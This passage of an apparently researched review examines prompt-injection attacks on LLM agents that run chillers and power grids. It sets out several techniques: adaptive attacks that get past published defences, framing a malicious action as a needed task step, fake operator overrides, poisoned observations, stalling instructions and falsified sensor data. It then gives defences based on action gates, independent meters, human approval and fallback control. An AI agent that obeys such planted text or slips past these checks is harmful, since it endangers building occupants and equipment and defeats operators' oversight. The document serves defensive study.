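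Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected LLM agents to Home Assistant through a limited set of tools. The agents used a temporary access token that the owner could revoke, and had no access to the operating system or network settings. When the researchers asked for information from the blocked areas, the agent tried the tools it had and failed. These limits could reduce the damage from an injection, although an injected command that used a permitted tool could still succeed. The study did not test any injected text, so it gives no ASR, and it did not compare normal performance with and without the limits.

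### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of the low success rates above come from fixed attack texts written without a particular defence in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker tailors the text to the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its adaptive attacker knowledge of the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. The reasoning is that a good defence should work even if the attacker knows how it works.

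The best-known study of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. The attack success rate rose above 90 percent for many of them. The attackers were unusually strong, with full knowledge of each defence and a great deal of computing power.

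Wang and colleagues report results for one of these methods, in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites the attack text, on the defences they had already tested with fixed attacks:

| Defence on AgentDojo | Highest ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 21.8% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 35.7% | 94% |
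| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1 finds and removes injected text) | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% |

The two columns may come from different set-ups, because the undefended agent completed 81.4 percent of normal tasks in the first test and 74.2 percent in the second. Even so, results against the fixed attacks were a poor predictor of how each defence would do against an attacker who adapted. Some of the texts that got past DataFilter presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task, an approach that also worked for Hofer and colleagues.

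Weaker attackers can also adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that adapts its attack texts using only whether each one succeeds, without information about which defence the agent uses. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but the adapted ones had an ASR of 28.0 percent. Five defences had kept the ASR near zero on this model, and all except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, did worse once the attack adapted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average ASR across defences on the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7 percent with the best fixed attack to 41.8 percent with the best adaptive one.

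Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine its actions. An instruction such as "deal with the open tickets" would therefore expose the chiller agent more than "report the chilled-water temperature". Owners can reduce this risk without a filter by giving the agent narrower tasks.

A tenant could also practise against the filter. Anyone can download many of the classifiers that Liu tested and try different wordings on them without sending the building a ticket. A private classifier trained on the building's own records would be harder to copy.

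Adding more filters does not necessarily help. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen and colleagues tested 66 set-ups built from 13 defences, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Without a defence, the ASR was 13.3 percent and the agent completed 80.0 percent of normal tasks. A combination of four defences reduced the ASR to zero, but the agent then completed only 5.0 percent of normal tasks (2 out of 40). In most of the failed tasks, one defence changed or removed something that another needed, or their combined restrictions blocked the agent. A simpler combination of delimiters and a restricted set of tools had an ASR of 0.4 percent, and the agent completed 77.5 percent of normal tasks. Both combinations had an ASR of 8.0 percent against attacks adapted to them.

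Designs that separate untrusted text from the planner have been tested less against adaptive attackers. Wen and colleagues report that *AGENTSYS* remained robust against such attackers. But according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it was still unknown in June 2026 whether defences that control an agent's actions can keep attack success rates near zero against a strong attacker who knows their rules. The paper proposes CaMeL and Progent as targets for stronger tests.

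## Defences that check commands before they reach equipment

An action gate can protect equipment even when nobody has noticed the injected text, because it checks the command rather than the text that led to it. A chilled-water setpoint of 14 °C is equally wrong whether it came from a planted work order, a model's mistake or a typing error. Like the alarm lock in *NRT-Bench*, the gate is ordinary code. It works only if the agent has no other way to write to the plant, so only the gate should have the BMS password.

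### Range and rate limits

The simplest gates compare a command with fixed numbers. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical office building allows chilled-water setpoints from 5 to 9 °C, and changes of at most 0.5 °C in any 15 minutes. The gate accepts a proposed setpoint r only if

5 ≤ r ≤ 9, and |r − s| ≤ 0.5 for every setpoint s in force during the previous 15 minutes

A gate that compared r only with the current setpoint would let the agent go from 7 to 9 °C in four quick writes.

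These limits block a jump to 14 °C or to the 12 °C in the tenant's note, but they do not block a gradual rise. The planted text could ask for one, or the agent might try a smaller step by itself after the gate rejects a large one. An agent that runs every 15 minutes can write 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9 °C in four runs, reaching the top of the range within an hour without breaking either rule. An agent that runs once a morning would need four days, and a nightly reset to 7 °C would keep it from getting past 7.5 °C.

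At 9 °C the chiller still runs normally, but the cooling coils have less spare capacity. With the same air and water flows, the heat a dry coil removes is proportional to the temperature difference between the air and water entering it. For air at 24 °C, raising the water from 7 to 9 °C cuts that difference from 17 to 15 degrees, so the coil removes about 12 percent less heat. The control valves open further to compensate on a mild day, but when they are already fully open on a hot afternoon, the rooms get warmer.

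Raising the water temperature from 7 °C to 9 °C reduces the coil's drying by a larger share than its cooling. Air at 24 °C and 50 percent relative humidity loses moisture only on surfaces colder than its dew point, about 13 °C, and the warmer water is only 4 degrees below that instead of 6. Room temperature readings may look normal while the air becomes damp enough to damage paper records or, over weeks, to encourage mould.

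A limit on the total change would stop the drift earlier. If the gate also compares each proposed setpoint with the 7 °C that an engineer approved, and sends any that differ by more than 1 °C to a person, the agent can reach only 8 °C without a person's approval. To detect the harm itself, the gate needs a humidity sensor in the air returning from the rooms. It could then block any further rise and restore 7 °C whenever the dew point there exceeds 15 °C. This check works regardless of how the setpoint reached its current value.

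The lower end of the range needs attention too. An attacker who held the water at 5 °C could waste energy all summer.

### Trying a command on a simulation

Fixed limits don't adjust to the plant's condition. A setpoint of 9 °C may be harmless in a half-empty building in April but harmful on a humid day in August. A gate can account for this by first running the command on a simulation of the plant.

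Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, describe a gate of this kind for LLM agents. Their main tests used a small simulated power grid in which some lines were already overloaded, and the agent had to repair the situation with several commands. The gate handles each proposed command in these steps:

1. It checks that the tool exists and that the values are within permitted bounds.

2. It copies the current state of the system, runs the command on the copy and calculates the new flow in every line. The live system stays as it was.

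3. It rejects the command if any line that was within its limit is now overloaded.

4. It rejects the command if any existing overload has grown by more than 5 percent, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.

5. It applies any command that passes these tests. The verdict is "pass" if no overload remains and "safe progress" if some do. After a rejection the agent can propose something else, up to three proposals per step.

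The gate never reads the model's prompt or reasoning, and each check took 17.5 to 30 milliseconds.

The "safe progress" verdict lets the agent make partial repairs. A stricter gate accepted only commands that removed every overload at once. It prevented recovery in all 120 test episodes, because each needed more than one command. With the full gate, the agent recovered in all 120. Building operators face a similar situation after a power cut, when many rooms are too warm and no single command can bring them all back within limits.

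Step 4 checks each line separately because the total overload can fall while one line gets much worse. Suppose two lines have overloads of 10 each and a command changes them to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one overload has almost doubled. In a building, a gate that added up the degrees above target across all rooms could accept a command that cooled 20 offices slightly and let the server room overheat.

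Zhou and colleagues then attacked the agent, which ran on the model Qwen3-14B. They assumed an attacker who could rewrite the system prompt and add text to everything the agent read, for the whole episode, but who could not alter the gate or the simulator. They used three families of attack:

- Prompt injection imitated an urgent operator override that demanded an aggressive setpoint.
- Observation poisoning added a false statement that all readings were normal.
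- Stalling told the agent to make tiny changes that would never fix the overloads. In one version this instruction came from a retrieved document.

None of the 60 attack episodes succeeded, so by the Wilson formula the true success rate could be as high as 6 percent. But the episodes were five repeats of 12 combinations, and the model was set to pick the most probable token each time. If the repeats always gave the same result, the test had only 12 independent cases and the true rate could be as high as 24 percent. The gate rejected many more proposals under prompt injection, which suggests that the planted text influenced the model.

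An attack counted as successful if the grid ended up worse than with no action, or if the agent reported a recovery while overloads remained. An attack that only stalled the agent and left the overloads in place therefore counted as a failure. A gate that blocks harmful commands can't make the agent issue a necessary one. For example, if a planted ticket persuades the chiller agent to ignore a warm server room, the gate has no command to reject.

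### Unsafe commands that simpler gates accept

In a fourth family of attacks, which targeted the gate's arithmetic, the attacker tried to push one line towards failure while keeping the total overload and the list of overloaded lines within normal bounds. In 120 constructed cases, a gate that checked only total overload accepted 43 of these commands, a gate that checked only for new overloads accepted 11, and the full gate accepted none.

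Zhou and colleagues also listed every unsafe single command in a set of grid situations and in CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings, and ran them all through five gates. No LLM took part in this comparison:

| What the gate compares before and after | Unsafe grid commands accepted (of 558) | Unsafe CityLearn commands accepted (of 11,311) |
|---|---|---|
| Total severity of all violations | 108 (19%) | 7,204 (64%) |
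| Severity of the worst violation | 46 (8%) | 6,761 (60%) |
| Number of violations, then total severity | 88 (16%) | 7,650 (68%) |
| Whether a new violation appears | 258 (46%) | 432 (4%) |
| New violations and the severity of each old one | 0 | 0 |

These percentages give the share of a constructed list of commands that each gate would accept. They are not attack success rates, because a real attacker would not choose commands at random, and one who knew the gate would pick one of the 432 that got through. The CityLearn scenarios involved battery charge levels and the power that buildings export to the grid, so the results do not cover chillers or humidity, although the method could.

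The zeros in the last row depend on a simulation that matches the real system exactly, which was true here because the "real" system was the same simulator. They also apply to one command at a time. Because each step may worsen an existing overload by 5 percent, eight accepted steps could worsen it by a factor of

1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48

or almost half. This is the same weakness as the drift to 9 °C, and the same remedy should help: the gate could compare each result with the state at the start of the episode as well as with the previous step.

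### When the simulation is wrong

Rafy's gate, TwinGridShield, shows how much an inaccurate simulation matters. It simulates each command on a model of a standard test grid and rejects any that would cut off part of the grid, overload a line, or exceed a limit on generation or on disconnecting customers. After a rejection, the grid stays as it was and the operator gets a list of the limits the command would have broken.

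In 500 simulated attack trials, 421 unsafe commands went through when nothing checked them, and 421 went through when software checked only their format. A filter for known attack phrases let through 210. TwinGridShield let through none and blocked no safe commands. A random program chose the commands, so the trials tested only the command checks.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Rafy used the same simulation to decide which commands were unsafe and to run the gate. Only a programming error could have let one through. In a more informative test, Rafy made the grid differ from the gate's model and measured the share of unsafe commands that the gate then accepted:

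| Difference between the grid and the gate's model | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each location is off by up to this much, in either direction | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Every line can carry this much less than the gate assumes | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Random errors in demand partly cancel out, but overestimating every line's capacity always makes commands look safer than they are. The same problem could arise at the chiller plant if the gate's simulation used a cooling capacity of 500 kW for a chiller that dirty tubes had reduced to 400 kW. The owner could feed measured capacities into the simulation or add a safety margin, though the margin would also block some harmless commands. Rafy tested only single commands, so the trial gives no evidence on gradual drift.

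### When the gate and the agent share false data

The main objection to simulation gates is that even a perfect simulation gives the wrong answer if it starts from false measurements. Xia tested this on the simulated local grid where agents decided whether solar plants could feed in more power. Here, software sent each request directly to the gates, without an LLM. The requests were deliberately difficult, because every safe one would bring the voltage to within 1 percent of the limit.

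A simulation gate that included the standard tests for bad data approved 3 percent of unsafe requests when the data was unaltered and 95 percent under attack. The attacker controlled the data that the solar plants reported through their vendor's cloud service, knew the operator's model of the grid, and changed the data just enough to hide the danger without triggering those tests. An agent that read the same data would probably have agreed with the gate, but its agreement would not have been evidence that a request was safe, because both relied on the same false readings.

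Xia's remedy is independent measurement. The gate reads four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker cannot alter, and adds the rise in voltage that the simulation predicts at each one. If m is the meter reading and Δ the predicted rise, the gate requires

m + Δ ≤ limit

at all four meters. It then carries out a quarter or half of the request and checks that the voltages respond as predicted before it allows the rest. The results for several gates were:

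| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Simulation plus a second reading of the falsified data | 94% | 3% |
| Simulation plus independent meters and a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

A wider margin was a poor substitute for independent data, because an attacker who knew the margin could aim just inside it. With the independent meters, however, the gate rejected 22 percent of safe requests. Xia reports that the check on meter readings would almost never reject a request further from the limit.

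The gate approved 8 percent of unsafe requests when it checked the four meter readings directly, but 32 percent when Xia mixed the readings into the overall estimate of the grid's state. Both versions had the same target for rejecting safe requests. In the mixed estimate, the false data from the solar plants largely outweighed the meter readings.

At first, an attacker who knew how the new gate worked could still get around it, because the simulation predicted the rise from each solar plant's reported output, which was one of the falsified values. Attacks that exploited this got 87 percent of unsafe requests through. Xia then changed the gate to calculate the rise from the operator's own commands, and the most successful adapted attack got 20 percent through. The gate therefore needs trustworthy inputs for both the prediction and the measurement.

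Independent meters gave less protection against mistakes in the operator's records, because the meters' labels came from the same records. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the new one approved 12 percent. A building has the same problem if an installer has swapped the labels of two thermometers.

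Suppose the chiller plant must keep the server room below 27 °C, and the gate's simulation predicts that a higher chilled-water setpoint will warm the room by 1.5 degrees. The room is at 26 °C, but an attacker has falsified the BMS reading to show 22 °C. A gate that uses the BMS reading predicts 23.5 °C and accepts the command, while a gate with its own thermometer predicts 27.5 °C and rejects it. The thermometer needs its own connection to the gate, because an attacker who controls the building's message broker could falsify any reading that passes through it.

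Xia also gave the new gate to Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory did not reduce the number of voltage violations, because the remaining ones came from the gate's own errors. Under the compulsory check, Haiku released 5 percentage points less of the extra power it could safely have released, and Sonnet 2 points less, but these differences are small enough to be chance. The reason to make the gate compulsory is that its use then doesn't depend on the model's habits, which a planted note had changed in Xia's earlier test.

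### Human approval

A gate can also hold a command until a person approves it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested this with an LLM assistant for operators of a simulated Greek transmission grid. The three tools that needed approval started forecasts or simulated a line failure, and none switched real equipment.

When the model proposed one of these actions, the software paused and issued a single-use token valid only for that user, that tool and those exact values. The token expired after five minutes by default. The operator had to approve the action on the screen; a reply in the chat did not count. In 1,416 runs with four models, including attacks, no such action went ahead without approval. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the checks and repeated the tests with one of the models, the action went ahead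 without approval in all 45 runs that required it. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

This design would have blocked both earlier ways around human approval. A single-use token rules out blanket approval like the WinCC engineer's, and requiring a separate action on the screen means a "yes" to another question can't be taken as approval, as it was with Gemini.

However, a token proves only that someone approved the command, and they may not have understood it. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the failure of one line when the task was to simulate the failure of two. The software correctly held the proposal, but a hurried operator could have approved it. The study couldn't measure this risk because a test script, rather than a human operator, approved the proposals automatically.

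People who approve a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In an invented example, the chiller agent proposes a change every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful, so a harmful request appears about every ten days. An operator who carefully reads one request in five, and recognises 90 percent of the harmful ones among those, will stop only 18 percent of the attacks. The result depends far more on how many requests the operator reads than on the operator's skill.

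*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. It also warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed.

The owner can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the gate handle routine cases. In the chiller plant, changes within 1 °C of the approved setpoint could go through automatically if they pass the other checks, and only larger changes would need a person's approval. Ordinary code should also generate the approval screen, because injected text can influence a summary written by the agent. The screen could show the point's name, the old and new values, and the ticket the agent read. An operator who sees that the request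 for warmer water came from a tenant rather than a contractor has a good reason to refuse it. If nobody responds, the approval request should expire and leave the setpoint unchanged.

### Running the plant without the model

Rejecting a command leaves the plant at its last accepted setpoint, which may be the result of an attack. If the agent has let the chilled-water setpoint drift to 9 °C and the gate then blocks all its later commands, the setpoint stays at 9 °C. The plant therefore needs a fallback controller that can take over without the LLM. In an office building, this can be as simple as the old schedule, with chilled water at 7 °C during working hours.

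On BACnet equipment, the agent's value stays in its slot of the priority array until something clears it, even if the agent has crashed. The fallback must therefore clear that slot or write to a higher-ranking one. A timer can clear the slot if the gate hasn't renewed the agent's value within, say, 30 minutes. The fallback should also start when the humidity check fails, the gate rejects several commands in a row, or an operator presses a button.

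An attacker might plant text that provokes repeated rejections to switch the agent off. The building would then lose any energy savings from the agent until someone investigated, but it would still have normal cooling. The fallback should run on the building's own controllers so that an internet or model provider outage can't disable it too.

Neubauer and colleagues call for a hard-coded fallback even when the LLM only advises a physics-based controller, and say that the LLM must never override that controller. They note that HVAC control loops work on timescales from seconds (some air dampers) to several minutes (switching chillers on and off). A person who has to notice that an agent has failed and take over by hand may be too slow for the faster loops.

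### Official guidance

The CISA guidance, published in December 2025, states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. It lists prompt injection separately, as a cybersecurity risk specific to AI.

The guidance's definition of OT includes building management systems, and its definition of safety covers physical harm to people or property. The warning would clearly apply to an LLM that controls smoke extraction. A chilled-water setpoint in an ordinary office mostly affects comfort and energy use, but the same setpoint could become a safety decision if the water also cools an operating theatre.

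For other kinds of control, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit what AI can do without a person in the loop. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to trigger human involvement. They also want AI-enabled processes to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. These recommendations closely match the gates described above, but the guidance gives no figures for how well they work.

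The guidance, which is voluntary, places LLMs mainly in business networks, where they may work on data exported from the equipment network. It favours designs that send data out of the equipment network without giving the AI system lasting access back into it. The chiller agent does not fit this pattern well because it has a write tool. It would come closer if it left its proposals in a queue outside the equipment network and a gate inside that network collected and checked them. The guidance also recommends that logs identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, which would help someone investigating an unexplained setpoint.

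*NIST Releases Tips & Tactics for Building Automation & Control System Cybersecurity* (Stouffer, 2026), an August post written with Michael Galler, introduces an at-a-glance guide to immediate steps for securing building systems, meant for owners with limited resources. It warns that connecting these systems to corporate networks and the cloud significantly raises the risk of cyberattack. The post does not discuss LLMs, but an agent that uses a cloud-hosted model and reads the company's tickets adds both kinds of connection.

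In September 2026 NIST also released a draft revision of its OT security guide, which was open for public comment until 30 November. The draft has a longer introduction to building automation and more advice on monitoring networks and protecting management functions. NIST did not list AI among the main changes, so building owners who want official advice on LLMs still have to rely mostly on the CISA guidance.

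### A minimum package for buildings

Neubauer and colleagues propose six minimum requirements for any LLM used in HVAC operations. The right-hand column applies them to the chiller plant:

| Requirement | Purpose | In the chiller plant |
|---|---|---|
| Base answers on trusted documents, metadata or logs | Reduce invented facts | The agent reads approved manuals and verified point lists |
| Human review before anything that affects safety | Keep decisions with qualified people | An engineer approves setpoints more than 1 °C from 7 °C |
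| Hard-coded limits outside the LLM | Enforce physical limits whatever the model does | The gate enforces 5–9 °C, 0.5 °C per 15 minutes and a humidity limit |
| A fallback controller or operator override | Keep the plant running if the LLM fails | The old schedule takes over and clears the agent's value |
| Logs of prompts, sources, outputs and overrides | Allow later investigation | The log links each setpoint to the tickets the agent read |
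| Tests on real data from the building before use | Find errors caused by local names and sensors | Engineers replay a past summer's readings and tickets |

The package is based on problems that recurred in published studies, not on a trial. The first requirement could help an attacker if the owner counts work orders as trusted documents, because a note planted in a work order would then be treated as approved. The last requirement would also need to specify that some of the replayed tickets contain planted instructions and false facts, and that engineers compare the results with a replay of the original tickets.

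Owners can test the gate without a language model. An engineer can write a short script that sends commands through the gate to a simulated plant, starting with a setpoint of 14 °C, then a series of half-degree rises, then a normal command while the BMS shows a false server-room temperature. If the gate stops all three before they do harm, it should also stop them when they come from whichever LLM the building uses.
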